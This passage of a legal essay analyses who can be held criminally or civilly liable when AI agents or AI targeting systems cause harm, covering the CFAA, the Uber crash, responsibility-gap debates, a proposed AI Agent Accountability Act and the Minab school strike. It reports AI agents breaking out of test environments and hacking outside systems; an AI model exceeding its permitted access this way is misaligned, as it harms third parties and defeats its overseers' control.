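But the engineer may know the failure rate. If one clean-up task in 10,000 destroys a stranger's records, a million tasks will destroy about 100 sets, and the chance that they destroy none is effectively zero. Taken literally, the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge covers this, but it would also cover every carmaker, since some buyers will certainly die in the cars. Kenneth Simons argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing a large activity will hurt someone is generally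 less blameworthy than knowing that one act will hurt a particular person. Courts mostly agree, and ask whether the risk was justified. That question again involves comparing the expected harm with the cost of the 50-cent confirmation step, as in product liability.

The developer company has no mind of its own, so US federal law holds it guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The agent doesn't count as an employee, so if the user works elsewhere and the engineer committed no crime, there is no crime to attribute to the developer.

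### What the US hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. It became newly controversial in 2026, after several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had faced criminal charges over these incidents as of 13 October.

One of the Act's main offences is obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond one's authorised access. Three others concern damage, which includes making data unavailable. Someone who sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage faces up to ten years in prison for a first offence. Someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage faces up to five. If the intruder was not reckless about the damage,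 the maximum is one year. A prosecutor who cannot prove that the defendant meant to do damage must therefore prove that the defendant meant to get in.

*United States v Morris* (1991) shows that a person can be convicted of a crime even when their software behaves unexpectedly. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. To avoid overloading machines, he made it check whether a computer already had a copy. Because an administrator could fake the result, he programmed the worm to copy itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer, and computers across the country crashed. The appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not wanted to harm anything, because he had built the worm to enter computers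 he had no right to use.

A developer whose agent breaks out of a test differs from Morris because nobody built the agent to enter the victim's system. Justice Department policy makes this difference harder for prosecutors to overcome. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), they must be ready to show that the accused already knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the staff believed the agent was attacking a practice target, they did not know those facts. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that a CFAA charge would not be the place to start under the present statute.

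Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has pointed out how odd this result looks. He told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of that company's summer incidents, they would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But the substitution adds the missing element, because an employee who did those things would have known what they were doing.

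Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, argues that only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. In Kajunju's view, another company is at least "knowing" after several incidents. A company that repeats an experiment with the same weak containment does have much less reason to be surprised. But knowing that some future run may break into some system is statistical knowledge, like that of the engineer above, and the CFAA requires intentional access to a computer. Repeated incidents seem better evidence of recklessness, which the Act accepts as the mental state for causing damage but not for access.

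A further difficulty is that the storage agent had permission to open every folder on the server. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for a bribe had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. On that reasoning, the agent may not have exceeded its access by opening a folder, and a prosecutor would have to rely on the offence of intentional damage.

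Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only someone who has violated it, and generally only if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Congress added a sentence in 2001 that rules out such suits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware, software or firmware. The Act therefore expressly excludes claims about a decision framework, at least in civil cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting victims of AI agents sue developers and operators under the CFAA, which would require Congress to change this sentence, among other things.

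### Doctrines that could fill the gap

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause harm through someone or something else. If a poisoner gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and the nurse administers it, the nurse is an innocent agent and the poisoner is the murderer. A federal statute similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person or another had performed it directly. So a user who tells an AI agent to steal a rival's customer list can't escape liability by pointing out that the agent chose the method.

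Wilful blindness extends this a little by treating someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. That could cover a user who tells the agent to get the list but not to say how it got it. In all these cases, though, the agent supplies only the act and the guilty mind has to belong to a human, so the doctrine does not cover a break-in that no human wanted.

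Liability for recklessness or negligence can rest on a decision made before the harmful event. In *People v Decina* (1956), a driver in Buffalo, New York, had an epileptic seizure at the wheel, and the car killed four children. Although an unconscious person cannot commit a crime, New York's highest court held that the driver could still be guilty, because the relevant conduct was his earlier decision to drive alone while knowing that a seizure might come at any time. A decision to release an agent, knowing that it sometimes attacks systems it was never asked to touch, has the same structure. The prosecution would need evidence about the decision framework, namely what the decision-makers knew about the agent's tendencies and what they did about them. It would not need to prove that anyone chose the harmful step.

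This matters most in homicide, where negligence can be enough for a conviction. After three teenagers burned to death in a Ford Pinto in 1978, Indiana prosecuted Ford itself for reckless homicide. The state's evidence was largely about where Ford had placed the fuel tank, but because the statute was newer than the car, the jury had to decide whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars in the weeks before the crash. It acquitted Ford. The trial showed that a manufacturer could be prosecuted over a design decision, but that such a case is hard to win.

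Failing to act is a crime only for someone with a legal duty to act, such as a parent. Creating a danger can also produce such a duty. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, because someone who accidentally starts a fire must do something about it once they notice. A developer's staff who saw in their monitoring that an agent was inside a stranger's network, and let it carry on to finish the experiment, would be in much the same position. Liability on this theory depends on what people knew and did during the incident, rather than on the design. This gives a developer with poor monitoring an undeserved advantage, because its staff are less likely to know what the agent is doing.

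Corporate liability varies the most between countries. The American rule, which dates from *New York Central v United States* (1909), is broad because any employee's crime can make the company liable, but it still requires a human offender. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a court let the jury add together what different employees knew. That would help prosecutors where one developer team knew an agent could hack and another knew its test environment was connected to the internet. But adding up knowledge does not produce an intention that none of the employees had, and several other courts have refused to combine states of mind this way.

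Under some statutes, courts can judge the company's framework directly. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in that breach. The jury may consider attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation that encouraged the failure. Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to find a company's fault in a "corporate culture" that tolerated or led to the offence, although prosecutors have rarely relied on this provision. The UK offence could fit quite well if an AI developer ignored its own safety team until an agent killed someone. It would not cover a deleted database or a hospital intrusion in which everybody survived, because the offence requires a death.

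### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only occupant was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change discarded the history it needed to predict where Herzberg was going. Its design made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the system predicted an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a second before responding, because Uber's engineers had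 added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

The NTSB nonetheless named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Police had found that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show and that Vasquez spent roughly a third of the drive looking down. Vasquez's lawyers later said the show was only playing in the background and that Vasquez had been checking work messages on a second phone. The NTSB said Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It blamed all of these on an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's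 weak oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

In March 2019, eight months before these findings, the Yavapai County Attorney had announced that there was no basis for charging Uber, without giving detailed reasons. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

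The outcome follows from the elements of the crime. Vasquez, the driver, had a specific duty at a specific moment, and a video of her face showed that she breached it. No other individual at Uber had done anything comparable. One engineer had chosen the one-second delay, somebody else had removed the second driver, and the people responsible for reviewing footage of the drivers had seldom done so. Each decision could pass for ordinary judgment in a test programme. An offence like the UK's corporate manslaughter would have let a jury consider them together.

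### Is nobody responsible, or too many people?

Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether anyone can be blamed for the harm that learning machines cause. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning from its surroundings acts on rules that nobody wrote and that its maker cannot predict, even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

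In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons that commit war crimes. In his view, it is unfair to blame the programmer if they disclosed that the machine was unpredictable, or the commanding officer if the machine chose its own target. He thought it made no sense to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that nobody should use such weapons.

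Madeleine Clare Elish observed that in practice people do find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human closest to a failing automated system often absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases was the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, where early accounts put more stress on the operators' mistakes than on the control room that misled them. Another was the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after an autopilot had done most of the flying.

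Vasquez fits this pattern imperfectly, because the NTSB put the driver's inattention first among the causes. Still, it was unfair that Vasquez was the only person held responsible for a failure that the same investigators traced to a whole organisation. A California driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, received probation in 2023 after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people, and Tesla faced no charges. In the storage example, the equivalent person would be whichever employee of the small business typed the instruction.

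In *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025), Maximilian Kiener argues that there is no responsibility gap, because many people are typically responsible for a harm that an AI system causes. The difficulty, in Kiener's view, is how to deal with so many. Whether Kiener or Matthias is right depends on what a person must be able to foresee and control to be responsible. If it is the particular output, Matthias is right that nobody can. If knowingly taking part in creating a risk is enough, many people could be responsible, including Uber's engineers, their managers and perhaps the officials who let the company test on public roads.

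Kiener has the stronger moral argument. People routinely hold an owner responsible for releasing a dangerous dog without expecting the owner to have predicted whom it would bite. But a small share of moral responsibility for a risk is not enough for a crime. Each of Uber's engineers may have deserved some blame without any of them having deviated grossly from what a reasonable engineer would do, so there can be a gap in criminal responsibility even when many people are morally responsible. This also helps to explain Elish's crumple zones, because when many people contributed to a harm, a prosecutor has good reason to pick the one whose fault is easiest to prove.

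### Why punish at all?

Damages can compensate a victim without anybody being convicted, so criminal law needs another justification. In 1958 the legal scholar Henry Hart argued that this justification is condemnation, and described a conviction as a "formal and solemn pronouncement of the moral condemnation of the community". A rich company can treat damages as a business expense and often insure against them, but its executives can't insure against prison. John Danaher added in 2016 that people want to punish someone after a serious wrong, and that robots could open a "retribution gap" in which there is no proper target for punishment. He worried that the public would then either lose trust in the law or look for scapegoats.

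The case against punishing people for behaviour they did not foresee is just as old. In *R v G* (2003), two English boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting them to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Under the rule that bound the trial judge, the boys were reckless if an ordinary adult would have seen the risk, and the jury convicted them. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned the rule because it punished people who had not realised the danger. The threat of punishment can't deter someone who doesn't see that it applies, and after an accident juries easily overestimate how obvious the risk was.

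That argument protects engineers whose model does something truly new. It gives much less protection to a company that has watched its agents break out of several test environments, because the only thing the company failed to foresee is who the next victim would be.

Punishing a company can also harm employees who had nothing to do with the crime. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its 2002 conviction over shredding documents about Enron, and thousands of uninvolved employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A Florida proposal that Forkast describes would deliberately use the threat of dissolution against AI companies that had practical control over an agent that committed a crime. Prosecutors might not carry out that threat against the developer of a widely used model because the company is too important.

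American law has a precedent for convicting individuals on very little fault. In *United States v Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because the president had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. The total fine was $250. Courts have accepted such a low standard largely because the penalty was so small, and it would be much harder to defend for an offence that carries years in prison.

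### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley said that agents are a product, and that if a company makes one "in a reckless kind of way" and it shuts down a bank or an emergency room, the makers should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans stressed competition with China, while the Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined.

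Ohm testified that hacking laws may fall short because their intent requirements assume a human offender. The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, along with ordinary state tort law, could partly make up for this in civil courts. Ohm also recommended strict liability for developers and operators when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury.

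Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in the same week. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as making both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. It would amend the CFAA and treat the two groups differently:

- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
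- A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do.

The US and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempt, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Murphy has stressed prison. Developers must prioritise safety "or Face Prison Time", according to the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, and 葉 reports his view that executives should face prison too. If the new offences followed the CFAA's existing scale, the maximum sentence for a first offence would be between one and ten years.

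The operator's offence is hard to interpret because an agent has no state of mind and so cannot literally be reckless. Mills describes the offence as knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. That could mean operators are guilty whenever they knowingly run an agent and it behaves in a way that would be reckless in a human. This would be close to vicarious liability for the agent's act, but punishable by prison. 葉's account requires the operator to know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, which would cover almost no one except deliberate attackers. Roll Call summarises Hawley's plan as "reckless deployment", which puts the recklessness in the operator's own decision. Suppose the small business's agent had broken into a neighbour's server to find more space. The business would probably be guilty on the first reading and innocent on the second, and on the third the outcome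 would depend on whether the business had ignored warnings. The third reading seems the fairest and fits best with the rest of criminal law.

The developer's offence applies a framework test in criminal law. A hacking incident would lead to the case, but the jury would not have to find that anyone at the company wanted, ordered or knew about the hacking. The capability element would be easy to prove against a frontier developer, since these companies test their models' hacking skills and publish the results. The trial would therefore be mostly about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which calls for the same evidence as a design-defect claim.

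It resembles the UK's failure-to-prevent offences, with two large differences. It needs no human offender, so it would cover an agent that acted on its own. And an American prosecutor would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas the British offences require the company to prove that they were adequate. A prosecutor can demand internal documents that METR's reviewers never saw, but reasonable doubt is hard to avoid if experts honestly disagree about whether a containment method was adequate.

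Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. An offence written for AI agents would treat an agent's developer more harshly than the maker of an ordinary program that did the same damage. The answer is presumably that an ordinary program seldom enters a stranger's network on its own, but Congress would then need a definition of "AI agent" that captures this difference and does not go out of date within a few years.

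The more serious objection is about fairness. "Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" describe ordinary negligence, which American law rarely punishes with prison. No binding federal standard specifies which safeguards are enough. Juries do decide what was reasonable in other criminal cases, and in *Nash v United States* (1913) the Supreme Court accepted that people can go to prison for misjudging a matter of degree. But drivers can draw on a century of shared experience of what is reasonable, and nobody has comparable experience of containing AI agents. Roll Call summarised Hawley's plan for AI firms as targeting "reckless design". The phrase suggests a better division, in which a developer that should have known of the risk would pay damages, and only people who saw the risk and grossly disregarded it would face prison.

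## How does the law of war divide responsibility between the attack and the weapon system?

Careless harm is even less likely to be a crime in war than in peacetime. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters, and an attack can be lawful even if it kills civilians. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has rules for each attack and further rules for the weapons, commanders and states behind it.

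Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it. But the Protocol's main rules on attacks apply to every state because they are also part of customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation.

### The rules for a single attack

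Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only enemy fighters and military objectives. A building's status depends on its use at the time, so a barracks that becomes a school is no longer a lawful target, though a school can become one if soldiers turn it into a barracks. When a school's status is in doubt, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian. The United States long denied that customary law required this presumption, but since 2023 the Pentagon's manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

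The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It sets no fixed number of acceptable deaths. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites the former Pentagon lawyer Sarah Harrison, who said that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on one occasion and plainly not on another. A program that allowed a set number of deaths for each type of target would therefore misapply the rule. The rule also depends on what the attacker expects. A planner who believes that a building is an unoccupied naval store expects no civilian deaths, so the attack can look proportionate however many people are inside.

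In such a case, responsibility depends almost entirely on precautions. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the standard resembles negligence.

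Article 57 concerns particular attacks, but it also affects how an army organises its intelligence. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there and wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about possible targets. One strike it examined hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to select a Yugoslav arms agency but identified the wrong location for it, and the databases used to check the site still listed the embassy at its old address. The committee saw no case against the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, or against senior leaders, who had relied on another agency's information. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building.

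### When an unlawful attack is a war crime

Failing to verify a target breaks the law of war but is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge. A person commits the crime of attacking civilians only if they meant to attack civilians, and the crime of causing excessive harm only if they knew the harm would be clearly excessive. An honest mistake about the target is a defence, even if a more careful officer would have avoided it.

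Some courts have required less than Article 30 does. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol treats reckless attacks on civilians as wilful, and that the Yugoslavia tribunal followed it. Suppose a targeting system estimates a 15% chance that a building is a school, and an officer who sees the estimate orders the strike without checking. The officer could be guilty under the tribunal's approach but probably not under Article 30, because a 15% chance is far from practical certainty. An officer who never considered that the building might be a school would not be guilty under either standard.

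National military law can punish ordinary carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty, but the penalties tend to be mild. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged nobody with a crime. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because nobody had meant to strike a hospital.

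### Duties that exist before the attack

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is the closest the law comes to a design test, but the state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. It is also unclear how far the duty covers software that only recommends targets. Scharf and Bazzy think such tools need a review, although the Geneva Conventions do not class them as weapons.

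A reviewer would also need to know what error rate is acceptable. Bo (2025) observes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have not agreed on how often an autonomous weapon may be wrong before it is inherently indiscriminate. The weapon may also be less accurate on a new battlefield than on test data. If a developer retrains the model every few weeks, it is unclear which changes would require another review.

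Under the doctrine of command responsibility, set out in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine partly assigns responsibility for a framework, since those steps include training, reporting and discipline, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. The United States helped to create the doctrine when it executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1946 over atrocities by troops he had failed to control.

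A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. If they break the law of war, the state owes compensation for the damage, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind.

| Rule | What it judges | Does it bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Mainly the attack | Yes, through custom, though the US disputes some details |
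| Review of new weapons | The weapon's design and expected use | Not through the Protocol, and custom is disputed; Pentagon policy has required reviews since 1974 |
| Command responsibility | The commander's control, once a subordinate commits a crime | Not through the Rome Statute; yes, through custom |
| State responsibility | The conduct of everyone acting for the state | Yes, but usually no court can enforce it |

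The United States' settlement with Iran shows how state responsibility works without a court's judgment. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis computer system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

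### Can a commander be responsible for an AI subordinate?

Much of the recent debate concerns Gaza, where Israel has used AI to recommend targets. Scharf and Bazzy draw on reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call about a system called Lavender, which initially flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants. According to those reports, up to 10% of its identifications were wrong, and analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Israel's military has denied that Lavender is a list of people approved for attack.

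If the reported figures are right, as many as 3,700 of those men had little or no connection to an armed group. An officer who approved the whole list would know that it contained many errors, even though any given name was probably correct. As with the engineer in the storage example, it is hard to treat that statistical knowledge as the intent that a serious crime requires.

Some scholars would solve the problem with strict criminal liability. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake base their version on an extended form of "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine under which people who join a criminal plan also answer for further crimes that were foreseeable. Scharf and Bazzy reply that this doctrine still requires foreseeability, so it does not support liability without fault. The doctrine also has weak legal support. The ICC has never applied it, and the tribunal for Cambodia held that it was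 not part of customary law as of 1975. Scharf and Bazzy also object to removing the fault requirement for such grave crimes. Doing so would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, and they warn that governments might use the negotiations to weaken the existing rules.

They propose instead that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" under command responsibility. A commander would have to make sure a system was properly designed and tested, supervise its use, and discipline the people responsible when it went wrong. Developers and procurement officers could count as commanders too, because they control parts of the system that an officer in the field cannot.

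They would also treat the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contributed to a dangerous system could be accessories to its crimes. They base this on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014. He had supplied weapons and support for an attack on a village, knowing what the attackers were likely to do.

Coco objects to both proposals on the ground that a commander or accessory is guilty only in connection with someone else's crime, and a machine can't commit a crime because it has no mens rea. Katanga helped human fighters who meant to kill. But if an AI system mistakes a shelter for a weapons store and everyone involved believes it is one, there is no guilty attacker for the commander to control or the developer to assist. Coco's objection seems right. A court that adopted Scharf and Bazzy's approach would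 be creating a new kind of offender, although they present it as a flexible reading of existing law.

Existing law can still hold some people responsible. Coco argues that users are easiest to convict if they deliberately use an AI system to attack civilians, because the system is then simply their weapon. The same is true of a hacker who corrupts an enemy's training data so that its weapons strike hospitals. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters could be guilty where the law requires only recklessness. The commander could also be held responsible for human subordinates who misuse the system to commit crimes.

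Developers are harder to hold criminally responsible. They can be guilty of aiding and abetting even if they did their work years earlier and far from the battlefield, but only if a human commits the main crime. Customary law requires the developer to know that the work assists a crime, while the Rome Statute seems to require that the developer act for the purpose of assisting it. A supplier who maintains a surveillance system for a government that is rounding up a minority might meet at least the first test, whereas an engineer whose model misclassifies a satellite photograph would meet neither. Coco suggests that states consider lowering the required mental element for some AI-related crimes.

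### Is the gap any worse than with human soldiers?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics exaggerate the accountability gap for autonomous weapons. In an article on the role of "the human" in objections to these weapons, Heller (2023) points out that the law already excuses many deadly mistakes. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, the gap matters only if it is larger than the one for human soldiers. Heller expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets, partly because they don't share human emotions and biases.

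Bo objects to comparing people with AI, because most armed forces plan to use them together. An error may begin with a mislabelled photograph, pass through a model and reach an analyst who has no time to question it. There are also no good statistics on how often human targeting goes wrong, which makes it hard to say that machines do better.

Bo also objects that the existing gap is not inevitable. Officials too readily call a strike a "mistake" when the failure was systemic, and everyone in the chain can believe that somebody else caused it. Bo expects prosecutions to depend increasingly on failures to supervise and on risks that people knowingly took. As of 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system. Bo fears that courts will blame the nearest operator, a pattern that Elish called a moral crumple zone.

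Heller is right about the present criminal law, since an honest mistake is a defence whether or not a computer contributed to it. But accuracy per target is the wrong measure of the danger if AI greatly increases the number of targets. Suppose human analysts find 50 targets a year and get 10% wrong, producing five bad targets. A system that finds 100 targets a day and gets 2% wrong produces 730 bad targets a year. These figures are invented, but the increase in scale is realistic. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that another Israeli system, Gospel, raised the number of targets from tens a year to hundreds a day.

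### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175. Most of the dead were children.

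The UN mission and American officials who spoke anonymously to the press attributed the strike to the United States. The Associated Press reported in July that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The US government had still not directly accepted blame.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from press accounts of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, describes a long failure of record-keeping. The military had classified the site as a military facility years before. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Air Force Times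 reports that Reuters found the school also had its own website.

The investigators reportedly also blamed over-reliance on the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone footage, intercepted messages and other data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials told reporters the Pentagon had used Maven to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

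The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes too far. The article, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg did report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. That recommendation would reflect a fault in the model if Maven's AI had misread an image, but mainly a fault in the records if Maven had only passed on an old entry from a military database.

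The role of Anthropic's model Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, is even less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Claude apparently was not decisive in selecting the targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion rather than a finding.

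In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). That conclusion is compatible with the press accounts, because the Americans may have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

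As of late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, what Maven displayed, or what checks anyone made.

### Who could answer for Minab?

The officer who approved the strike may have broken the duty to verify the target. The strike came on the opening day of a campaign that the United States had chosen to start, and the site had been on record for years, so there was probably time to look at recent images. But if the officer honestly believed that the building was still military, the officer did not intend to attack civilians. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that the officer suspected it might be a school. Without that evidence, the most realistic charge is dereliction of duty under American military law. The ICC could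 not ordinarily hear the case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

The officer's commander is in a similar position. If nobody below committed a war crime, command responsibility does not apply, even if the headquarters was badly run. But if the commander had known that target files were out of date and let the strikes go ahead anyway, that would be evidence of the commander's own recklessness. Decisions to cut staff who protected civilians may have contributed, but would be even harder to treat as crimes.

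The United States is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. A state acts through all of its officials, so there is a strong argument that it is responsible even if its analyst's note never reached its targeting staff. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction. But if the press accounts are accurate, the United States probably breached its duty to verify, since the correct information was in its own files and on the internet. Enforcement is difficult because the United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and has ended the friendship treaty on which Iran partly relied in the airliner case. The families could not easily sue in American courts either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

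Palantir could be criminally liable as an accessory only if a human committed a crime and the company's staff knowingly assisted it, and nothing public suggests that this happened. A product liability claim would have to show that Maven was defective, perhaps because it did not warn users about old data. Palantir's statement suggests its likely defence, but the outcome would depend heavily on what it had promised the Pentagon and what its staff knew about how people used the system. An American court might never consider whether Maven was defective. Families of the Flight 655 victims sued the makers of Aegis as well as the government, and in *Koohi v United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because they arose from combat. The same rule would probably protect Palantir, and Anthropic too if anyone could show that Claude contributed.

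The law of war regulates individual attacks, but it also requires states to verify targets properly, control their forces and compensate for violations, and parties to the Protocol must review new weapons. The law on war crimes focuses much more on individual attacks, because war crimes usually require a person who knowingly chose an unlawful attack. According to press accounts, the worst failures behind Minab were an old database entry and a note that nobody connected to it. The law of war includes duties that cover failures like these, but no court is likely to enforce those duties.

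## Can the law judge the AI's act and make the developer pay?

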